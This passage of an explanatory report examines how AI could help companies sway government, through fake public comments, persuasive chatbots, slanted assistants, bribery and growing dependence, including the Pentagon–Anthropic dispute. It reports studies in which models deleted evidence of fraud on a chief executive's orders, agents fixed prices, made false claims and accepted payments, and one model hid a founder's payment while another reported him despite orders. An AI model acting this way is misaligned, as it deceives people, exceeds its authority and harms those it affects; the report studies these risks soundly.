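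Three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay about $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The broadband companies paid nothing, because the attorney general found no evidence that they had direct knowledge of the fraud. As with bribes, an intermediary protects the client, because a company can order a certain amount of public support without asking how the contractor finds it.

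### Would an official notice?

Form letters are easy to spot because they repeat the same sentences. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could write messages that are harder to spot (*The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, 2023). They sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators on six issues, including guns, schools and taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the others.

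Legislators answered 17.3 percent of the human emails and 15.4 percent of the AI ones. The rates were almost the same for emails about guns and health, and slightly higher for the AI emails about education. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter or cared what it said, since many offices answer nearly everything. But GPT-3's writing was crude by today's standards, and there is little reason to think an aide could identify a current model's letters by reading them.

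### The gas heater campaigns

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution for 17 million people around Los Angeles voted seven to five to reject rules meant to shift sales from gas heaters to electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items attract only a handful. Consultant Matt Klink had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform, to generate the emails. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. He did not say who paid, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints the Los Angeles Times investigation.

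That headline goes further than the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign. The agency's staff asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about it. One email thanked the agency's chief for opposing a rule that his staff had drafted. This is suspicious, but five replies can't establish how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. CiviClick said it had contacted more than half a million people, so the emails could all be real if 4 percent of them had agreed to send one.

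Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The result would have been different if two members had voted the other way. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

There is better evidence of forgery around San Francisco, where the regional air agency planned to phase out gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the emails asking the agency to wait, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid for them. Ten people named as senders of emails against the agency's rules told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had sent nothing. The agency's staff recommended a year's delay. Chevron, a member of the Council,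 gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while it was campaigning against the rules, but neither has explained what the money was for. A regional board may mistake 85 emails for strong local opposition, even though so few would have gone unnoticed among the FCC's 22 million.

Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails that CiviClick had helped produce in support of a gas pipeline, but the constituents who received the replies had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Ohio officials have received apparently fake comments against clean energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), though nobody has shown that AI wrote them.

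Some letters are hard to classify as real or fake. *Before Astroturfing for Paramount*, in The Contrarian, reports that an AI program used by an advocacy group called Neighbors changed the writer's answer and produced fake user stories, though the writer allowed that this might be a coding error. With such a tool, a real person can agree to send a letter and end up telling an official about things that never happened to her.

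### How governments responded

State legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). California also passed two laws. The state already barred lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support or writing in a real person's name without consent. One of the new laws, described in GovBuddy's *AB 1736* (2026), extends this ban to the companies that employ them. The law refers to state officials, so it may not protect a regional air board.

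GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) describes a law that covers government agencies more broadly and forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own letters if they don't send many more than a person normally would. But a company that leaves everything to a contractor can say it didn't know, as the broadband companies could, and a contractor who forges letters without AI doesn't break this law.

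The same law lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide. These tools cover images, audio and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), so they may not work on emails. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill because they thought it would create obstacles for ordinary people and do little about fraud.

In *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024), the White House regulatory office said it was working on more checks that commenters were human. In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) switched off a tool that advocacy groups had used to submit their supporters' comments, according to *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. H.R. 9643, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have agencies label mass comments and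 would not require them to post every copy. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI-written comments.

An agency that wants to stop forgery needs to know whether the named person agreed to the letter. Screening for AI is probably the wrong approach, because honest people use it too. The agency could email each sender and count only the letters that senders confirm, though some real supporters wouldn't reply. The Los Angeles agency is considering a secure portal for comments.

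### A flood of real letters

Confirming names would not stop an agency from being overloaded with letters. Suppose 20,000 people each ask an AI model to write to the agency about the groundwater rules. At three minutes a letter, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year of one official's time. Staff can sort identical form letters in an afternoon, but these would all be different. In Britain, a service called Objector already scans planning applications for possible objections and writes the letters in minutes.

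Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a million coherent submissions could overwhelm an agency even if each one followed the rules. They add that officials have treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows or cares about the subject, and that a fluent letter no longer shows this.

So far, federal records don't show that comments are overwhelming agencies. *DOCKET* (2026) links 42.3 million comments to the rules they concerned, and finds that commenters usually discuss specific provisions and bring specialised knowledge about a third of the time. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted commenters' wording in 11 to 26 percent of cases. People presumably wrote many of these comments before AI tools were common, so the record is a less reliable guide to the next few years.

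Tran and colleagues found little sign of information capture in comments on AI rules, but this doesn't settle the matter. They started with 13,698 comments and excluded more than 10,000 short ones, along with all mass campaigns, the kind of comments that would make up a flood. They excluded the campaigns because earlier research had found that mass comments have little measurable influence on final federal rules. Federal agencies have to defend their rules in court, where the number of letters carries little weight. Elected officials, including several on the Los Angeles air board, have more reason to count letters. Fake support is therefore more likely to work on a city council or a legislator than on the Environmental Protection Agency. Agencies can also use AI to group similar arguments, which would reduce how much they have to read.

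### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

AI can change voters' minds, at least for a while. The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 707 issues.

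The models shifted people's views by about 9 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 percent, and giving a model better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than a point.

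The most effective technique was to pack the conversation with factual claims, but many of them were wrong. When the researchers told GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by nearly 16 points, or 26 among those who had disagreed at the start, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate. The errors probably didn't make the model more persuasive, because telling a model to deceive didn't make it more effective. It seems more likely that a model runs out of true claims when it is asked for more and more facts.

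If a company trains a chatbot only to persuade people, the chatbot may start making false claims even if no one asks it to lie.

Views about candidates are harder to shift. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for a candidate before three elections. Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. Some of the effect remained a month later. The models became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Models supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

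Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. This result is more relevant to companies than the results about presidents, because most of what companies want from government concerns similarly obscure issues, such as the regulation of a solvent, on which few people have settled opinions.

### Getting people to listen

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, usually for money, and had a reason to keep talking. A campaign has to get people's attention first. If the chemical maker sends a link to a million voters, 1 percent of them talk to its chatbot, and those people move by 10 points, the average shift across everyone contacted is a tenth of a point. An advertisement that moved its viewers by only half a point would produce three times that average shift if 60 percent of the voters watched it. The people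 who click on the link may also differ from other voters, and they may trust the chatbot less once they learn who is paying for it.

Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*. In experiments with 10,417 people, AI models were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But it is much harder to find millions of people who will chat with a political bot than to buy more advertising quickly.

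The effect of AI persuasion also depends on whether opponents respond. Kalla and Broockman, who ran the experiment on donors and meetings, reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact in American general elections has an average persuasive effect of zero. By the general election, voters have heard from both sides and mostly know which party they support. If both sides use chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out. The solvent ban is different because the company might be the only one talking about it.

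### When the company owns the assistant

A company with a popular AI assistant already has its users' attention, because they come to it for answers. Hundreds of millions of people ask assistants questions, including some about politics.

Suppose such a company wanted voters to oppose a state AI bill. It could add a line to the hidden instructions its assistant receives before each conversation, but users often extract these. It could instead train the model to favour certain answers. Users would then have no written instruction to find, but employees would have to prepare the training and check that it worked, and any of them could tell a journalist. The slant would also have to be slight, because anyone can put the same question to a rival's assistant. For example, the assistant might mention the cost of complying with the bill first and the accidents it could prevent last.

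People may not notice a slant like that. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those given an AI writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and their own views moved towards it in a survey afterwards. Most seemed unaware of the assistant's opinion.

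But few people ask the assistant about a particular bill. If 200,000 did, and its slant changed one mind in 50, the company would gain 4,000 supporters scattered across a state. It might gain more by influencing the legislative aides who use the assistant to summarise the bill.

Audits have found political slants in assistants, though not of this kind. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Asking a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Such results depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models give different answers when they can respond freely than when they must pick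 from a list.

A left-leaning slant is not evidence that a company is using its AI assistant to promote its own interests. AI companies disagree about state AI laws, liability for disasters and chip exports, so a better test would be to ask each company's assistant about these issues and check whether its answers lean towards its maker's position. Researchers would also need to ask about regulation in other industries, since a model's answers might lean for or against regulation in general.

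There is no documented case of a company secretly biasing its AI assistant to get a policy it wanted. The nearest examples involve Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval. That July, users noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. Neither case concerned a law that xAI wanted, and users caught both quickly. A subtler bias would be harder to catch, so the lack of documented cases is only mildly reassuring.

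Companies have openly used their products to lobby, with mixed results. In 2015 Uber added a feature to its New York app that showed long waits or no cars, to illustrate what it said would happen under the mayor's proposed limit on drivers. The city shelved the limit within days and did not impose one until 2018. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban it. Many did, which demonstrated the power over users that members of Congress had worried about in a foreign-owned company. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it 352 to 65 the next week.

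An AI assistant can also help industry without anyone planning it. *DOCKET* asked AI models how proposed rules should change and found that they mostly repeated claims from government and industry commenters. They rarely made points raised by unions, advocates or individuals, even when told to play one of them. Someone whose groundwater is affected by a chemical rule could ask an assistant to help her write to the agency and end up sending it the chemical maker's arguments.

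## Does AI make outright bribery easier or harder?

A bribe goes straight to the official, whereas fake letters and persuasive chatbots influence officials through the public. Bribery requires an official willing to take the bribe, a promise that both sides believe although no court will enforce it, a way to pay, and silence from everyone who knows. AI may make it easier to keep a bribe secret inside a company, but it seems to help much less with the rest.

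### The official, the promise and the payment

Suppose the chemical maker wants to pay a senator to delete the groundwater clause. It first has to guess whether she would accept, because if she refuses, she can report the offer. AI can collect everything on the public record about her, but that record rarely shows whether someone would take a bribe. The company would probably still need someone who knows her to judge that.

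The official also has to trust the company. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) would make an odd go-between, because a sensible official would assume that it kept a copy of everything. AI could work out the complicated offers in Dal Bó's pivotal scheme, but that scheme was hard to use for reasons other than the arithmetic. The money still has to reach the official or someone she chooses, usually through accounts that belong to real people.

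### Employees who might talk

People inside the company have to draft the contract and approve the payment, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. Suppose eight people know about a scheme and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody reports it is 43 percent. If AI replaced five of them, the chance would rise to 73 percent.

That assumes the AI would go along with the scheme. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at a fictional bank and told them to protect profits and obey the chief executive. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, confronted the chief executive and been hurt. The chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages.

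Each model faced this scenario ten times. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, and in 85 of those their written reasoning showed that they had recognised signs of fraud or violence. GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted the evidence every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every time and GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time. Although this was only one scenario and newer models have since replaced most of those tested, a company needs to find only one model that will obey.

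AI can't replace people outside the company. In Ohio, the person who went to the FBI was a campaign worker the schemers had tried to bribe.

### Do people cheat more through a machine?

Executives may also find it easier to do wrong when a machine does it for them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first two, people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

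| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The dial let people get the lie without asking for it. An executive who tells an agent to get the groundwater clause removed from the bill, and doesn't ask how, is in a similar position.

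In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, which the researchers gave to both AI models and other people. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42 percent of the human agents obeyed, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a game about evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The human agents who refused gave up a bonus they would have earned for obeying. An explicit ban on the specific lie, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best on the models. General reminders about honesty were much less effective on most models.

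In the die game, people asked for no more cheating from machines than from other people, and in the tax game they asked for only slightly more. The bigger danger is therefore that a machine will carry out a request that many employees would refuse. But the participants could gain only small sums and did not risk prison, and the models tested were old by 2026.

### What do agents do when told to make money?

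An agent might also offer a bribe that nobody asked for. Most of the relevant tests involve business rivals rather than officials. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in simulated businesses, has models run competing vending machines for a simulated year. The Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung on 20 models that had instructions to maximise profit and none about ethics. Agents fixed prices with competitors and invented policies to avoid giving refunds. Three of them formed a cartel, called it the Bay Street Triumvirate, and quarrelled when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

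*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such behaviour was in 2,583 emails between agents built on 13 models. It found false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats in 12.6 percent of the emails. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, and more capable models were no worse. About two-thirds of these emails contained false claims, some of which may have been mistakes. Li and colleagues could confirm bad intent from the agents' reasoning in only 33 of 218 cases, though Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate.

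They also found that agents kept 57 percent of the promises of money or goods made in the bad emails, compared with 32 percent of those made in ordinary emails. So agents can sometimes stick to a shady bargain that no court will enforce.

Behaviour also varies between models from the same company. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8, though Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. Claude Opus 5 made up supplier bids and broke agreements with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but was worse at running the business. A company that chooses its agents by their profits could unintentionally end up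 with the less honest ones.

Instructions can help prevent AI agents from colluding. In an experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents told to maximise profit earned more than they would have under normal competition. The extra profit disappeared when the researchers also told them to avoid collusion.

### Could someone bribe an AI official?

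Governments have started to give AI systems work that companies might pay to influence. In 2025 Albania appointed an AI system as a minister to tackle corruption. Such a system has no personal need for money, but it might still respond to the offer of a bribe.

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports the test closest to bribery, in which groups of five AI agents played a game 4,320 times. Each agent received ten points a round and could put some of them into a pool that benefited everyone. One agent, the leader, could fine the others, and in many of the games they could offer it payments. For games with private payments, the table shows the average fine that leaders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave to agents who put nothing into the pool.

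| Leader's instructions | Fine if the agent offered nothing | Fine if the agent offered a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Maximise its own and the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The rules did not stop a leader from taking a payment and still imposing the full fine. Agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered payments, and their leaders were no more lenient toward those that did.

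Allowing payments cut the GPT groups' earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent when payments were private, and by 8.4 to 20.2 percent when everyone could see them. When payments were public, the agents could see that paying worked but could not replace the leader, whereas voters can remove a legislator.

Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had AI agents play government bodies, such as a treasury and a parliament. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, bribery or similar abuse appeared in 60 percent of runs under one set of institutions and in none under another. With GPT-5 mini, the share ranged from 30 to 75 percent. The institutions were only roughly sketched, and another AI model judged the results. Still, the results suggest that an agency needs to consider who checks a model's decisions, even if it chooses an honest model.

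### Searching for bribes

Investigators can use AI too. Brazil's comptroller general has shared Alice, a tool that looks for suspicious tenders, with states and cities. Vedanta and Kumaraguru also cite a Reuters report that China is using AI to look for corruption in public bidding.

Two academic studies show what such tools might achieve. Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model on the budgets of Brazilian municipalities that auditors had already checked for corruption. They estimated that using it to choose where to audit would uncover almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as choosing at random. Martin Huber and David Imhof (2019) tested a method for detecting whether Swiss construction companies had secretly agreed who would win a tender. It classified more than 80 percent of tenders correctly.

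Even so, most of the contracts it flags could be honest. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 80 percent of honest contracts and 80 percent of corrupt ones, and an agency runs it on 10,000 contracts, of which 100 are corrupt. It would flag 80 corrupt contracts and 1,980 honest ones. Investigators could narrow these down by checking who owns the companies and where the money went, but they would have to be careful. Belgian investigators confused an MEP with a village mayor even though they had real bank transactions to work from.

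Better detection tools need reliable examples to learn from, but few exist, according to *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026), a study from Ecuador. Models trained on past convictions may also miss kinds of bribery that nobody has discovered yet.

These tools mainly analyze contracts and budgets, where there are thousands of similar cases to compare. For bribes to legislators, AI may help investigators more once an investigation has begun, by searching seized messages and bank records for signs of a deal.

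### Should an AI report its own company?

Some models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being asked. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his start-up and had paid himself $35,000. In one run, the model removed the payment from a spreadsheet and drafted a misleading reply to an investor, though it refused to rewrite the board's minutes. In another, it told the company's lawyer what it had found and warned investors, even though the founder had told it to stop. The researchers were searching for failures, so these runs can't show how common either response is.

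If AI replaces the employees who might have reported a bribe, an AI could report it instead. But it may see only some of the evidence, and a lawful consulting fee can look like a disguised bribe. If AI agents handled ten million company tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000, they would make 100 false accusations a day. Someone could also plant a document to trigger a report against a rival.

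Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models rules out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, partly because the company did not trust the models' judgement enough. AI companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious, since few customers would buy a product that might report them. A more modest approach is for the agent to refuse to help and alert someone senior at the company using it, which works only if that person isn't involved in the scheme.

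### Who is guilty if an agent makes the offer?

An executive who tells an AI agent to bribe a senator is guilty of bribery, because the federal statute covers indirect offers. The senator is also guilty if she knowingly accepts the bribe in return for her vote, regardless of who or what offered it.

Holding someone criminally responsible is harder if an executive asked an AI agent only to get a clause removed and the AI decided to offer a bribe. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) calls this a responsibility gap. The law treats AI as software without a mind, so it cannot have criminal intent, and its user and developer may not have foreseen what it would do. American companies are normally liable for crimes that their employees or agents commit for the company's benefit, but in this case no person may have committed a crime. Britain's Bribery Act punishes companies that fail to prevent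 bribery on their behalf, but it also seems to require a person who would be guilty of the bribery.

An executive who strongly suspects what the agent is doing and avoids finding out is at greater legal risk, because American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. *Goal or Rules*, from heise online, describes a benchmark that distinguishes agents that break rules on a user's orders from those that break them to reach a target. Prosecutors would need to make the same distinction. The agent's logs could help, particularly if they record what the executive asked for and read afterwards.

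Krook would make users liable for recklessness, and in some cases without proof of fault if the risk was common knowledge. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the simplest answer may be to hold the supervising managers responsible, but that much of the benefit of agents disappears if a person has to check every decision. Liability without fault is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine on a company than when it is a prison sentence. As more tests show profit-seeking agents breaking rules, companies will find it harder to argue that they couldn't have foreseen a bribe.

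### Would a company still choose bribery?

The chemical maker can hire lobbyists and fund a super PAC without anyone risking prison, and AI makes some of this legal work cheaper. For most American companies, AI will therefore probably matter more for lobbying than for bribery. Bribery still appeals because it can buy a specific decision from a specific person, whereas Kang found that lobbying barely changes a proposal's chances.

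The comparison also depends on enforcement. Suppose a bribe would secure the solvent ban, which is worth $100 million to the company, and the fine for bribery is $300 million. If prosecutors have a 40 percent chance of catching the company, the expected fine is $120 million, so the bribe loses money on average. If the chance falls to 10 percent, the expected fine is $30 million and the bribe may be profitable, though fear of prison could still deter the executives.

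The Supreme Court has narrowed American bribery law, and the Justice Department paused most new foreign bribery investigations for part of 2025. Better detection tools won't make up for this if prosecutors don't pursue the cases those tools uncover. Preventing bribery would then depend more on employees refusing to take part, and a company with obedient AI agents would need fewer employees.

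## Could a company become too powerful to govern before AGI?

A company with obedient AI agents would still have to deal with prosecutors, judges and voters, but some researchers fear that AI could make a company so rich, and so necessary to the government, that it could mostly ignore them. A company would be too powerful to govern if elected officials could not make it obey a law they wanted to enforce. This is more extreme than capture, in which officials could act against a company but regularly choose not to.

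The argument that AI could bring this about has five steps:

1. AI makes a few companies extremely rich.
2. Influence over government costs little compared with that wealth.
3. Governments come to depend on the companies' systems and expertise.
4. Workers and taxpayers lose the leverage that makes governments listen to them.
5. Laws change too slowly to stop any of this.

If each of the five steps had a 70 percent chance, independently of the others, the chance that all five would happen would be about 17 percent. But the steps are not independent, since a rich company can lobby to slow the law down, and a company might escape control without all five.

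### Elections that decide very little

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, described one possible outcome in an interview with 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, the United States still holds elections, but the parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so they choose people those companies approve of. Nobody has a job, and the candidates compete to offer the best handouts. Voters are getting richer and go along with it. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

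This scenario doesn't require anyone to bribe an official or stage a coup. Hadshar also worries about coups, but expects wealth and public confusion about what is happening to matter a great deal.

Jan Kulveit and five co-authors make a related argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and states serve ordinary people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles bit by bit, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans the result. Companies that profit from the change can also speed it up by using their money to shape laws and culture.

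Both arguments are mainly about a future in which AI can do nearly all work. Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond the systems of the time, she would expect only "moderate power concentration", within the range seen in history.

### Will AI companies stay rich?

AI companies can become very large without AGI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). But the company had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts. If an AI company has to pay most of its revenue to the owners of chips and data centres, those owners may end up with more of the wealth.

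In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers two possibilities. In the first, the best AI continues to require huge investment and secret knowledge, so a few companies keep their lead and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. Their customers reorganise around AI and find it hard to leave, so the companies can raise prices. They can also punish a customer, or a whole country, by cutting off access.

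In the other case, advanced AI is cheap to build and run almost anywhere. Competitors drive down profits, and a company gains little power by threatening to cut off someone's access. Carvalho thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful, inexpensive model in January 2025. Some companies might still get rich by selling popular products built on cheap models, much as Google and Facebook did on the internet. Carvalho presents the worst outcomes as a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but catastrophic.

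### What $60 million means to an AI company

FirstEnergy paid about $60 million to get an ally elected speaker of the Ohio House and a bailout passed. Anthropic took in about that much every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026, and the sum is about 0.35 percent of its revenue for that quarter. The comparison is only about size, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has bribed anyone.

Spending another $60 million would have increased Anthropic's operating loss by about 11 percent. Investors who value the company at close to $1 trillion could easily cover the extra loss. All recorded federal lobbying in 2025 cost $5.33 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's revenue for that one quarter.

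If money were the main limit on influence, AI companies would probably spend much more than they do. If the rate Kang estimated for energy companies with no opponents held for larger sums, $125 million would raise a proposal's chances by 50 percentage points, and any leading AI company could afford to spend that on several proposals a year.

The rate almost certainly does not hold at higher levels of spending. Congress has 535 voting members with limited time, and the tenth lobbyist from the same company probably tells them little that the first nine didn't. Heavy spending also attracts reporters and gives opponents something to campaign against. AI companies can afford much more influence than anyone can sell them, so their wealth supports the chain less than the $60 million comparison suggests.

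### When the government needs the company

A government can come to depend on a company's AI long before AGI. Suppose the Environmental Protection Agency uses one company's system to check pollution reports, and switching to another supplier would cost $40 million. The current supplier could charge up to $40 million extra before the agency would save money by switching. It could also let officials know it was unhappy about a proposed rule on data centres' generators. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Carvalho applies the idea to businesses that buy AI, but it fits government agencies just as well.

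The agency may also need the supplier's help to understand what it has bought. Hadshar pointed out that if one company were far ahead, the military might struggle to check that company's systems, because only the company's own AI would be good enough to do it.

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extreme risks from AI, asks more narrowly whether governments will still be able to restrain AI development if they decide it is too dangerous. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) rates AI companies' political influence as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as hard to reverse. This seems right, since voters can replace politicians who are too close to a company faster than an army can replace software it uses every day. Barnett adds that a government could stop companies from training more powerful models while letting people keep using existing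 ones, which would make restraint less disruptive.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how far the US military depended on one AI company. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the new wording, and it refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

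Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials more often give that label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments. MeriTalk reported in April that defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their Pentagon work, though they could still use it elsewhere.

The Pentagon gave itself until early September, 180 days, to remove Claude, but missed the deadline. Claude was part of several systems, including Maven, a data platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence, according to a Korean report of a BBC story, 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. That report puts the delay at about two months, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts it at more than a month. The shorter figure better fits the BBC's report on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

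Leaving therefore took about seven months. It might have taken far longer if the Pentagon had not had OpenAI, Google and xAI as alternatives. By September it was already deploying other advanced models adapted for military use, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But in May, while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting of Anthropic in court, the administration was also trying to work out how to use the company's new model, Mythos, against cyber threats, according to *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026).

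Courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. She found that officials wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model.

On September 25 an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The judges reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions"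 as that kind of risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Lin's ruling remained in effect.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

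The dispute is good evidence that a government can still act quickly against a very valuable AI company, since the designation came five days after Anthropic's refusal. But it also shows that refusing to buy from a company has limited effect. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and still brought in $17 billion in the quarter when the appeals court ruled against it. A government that could only cancel contracts would have little power over a company with so many other customers.

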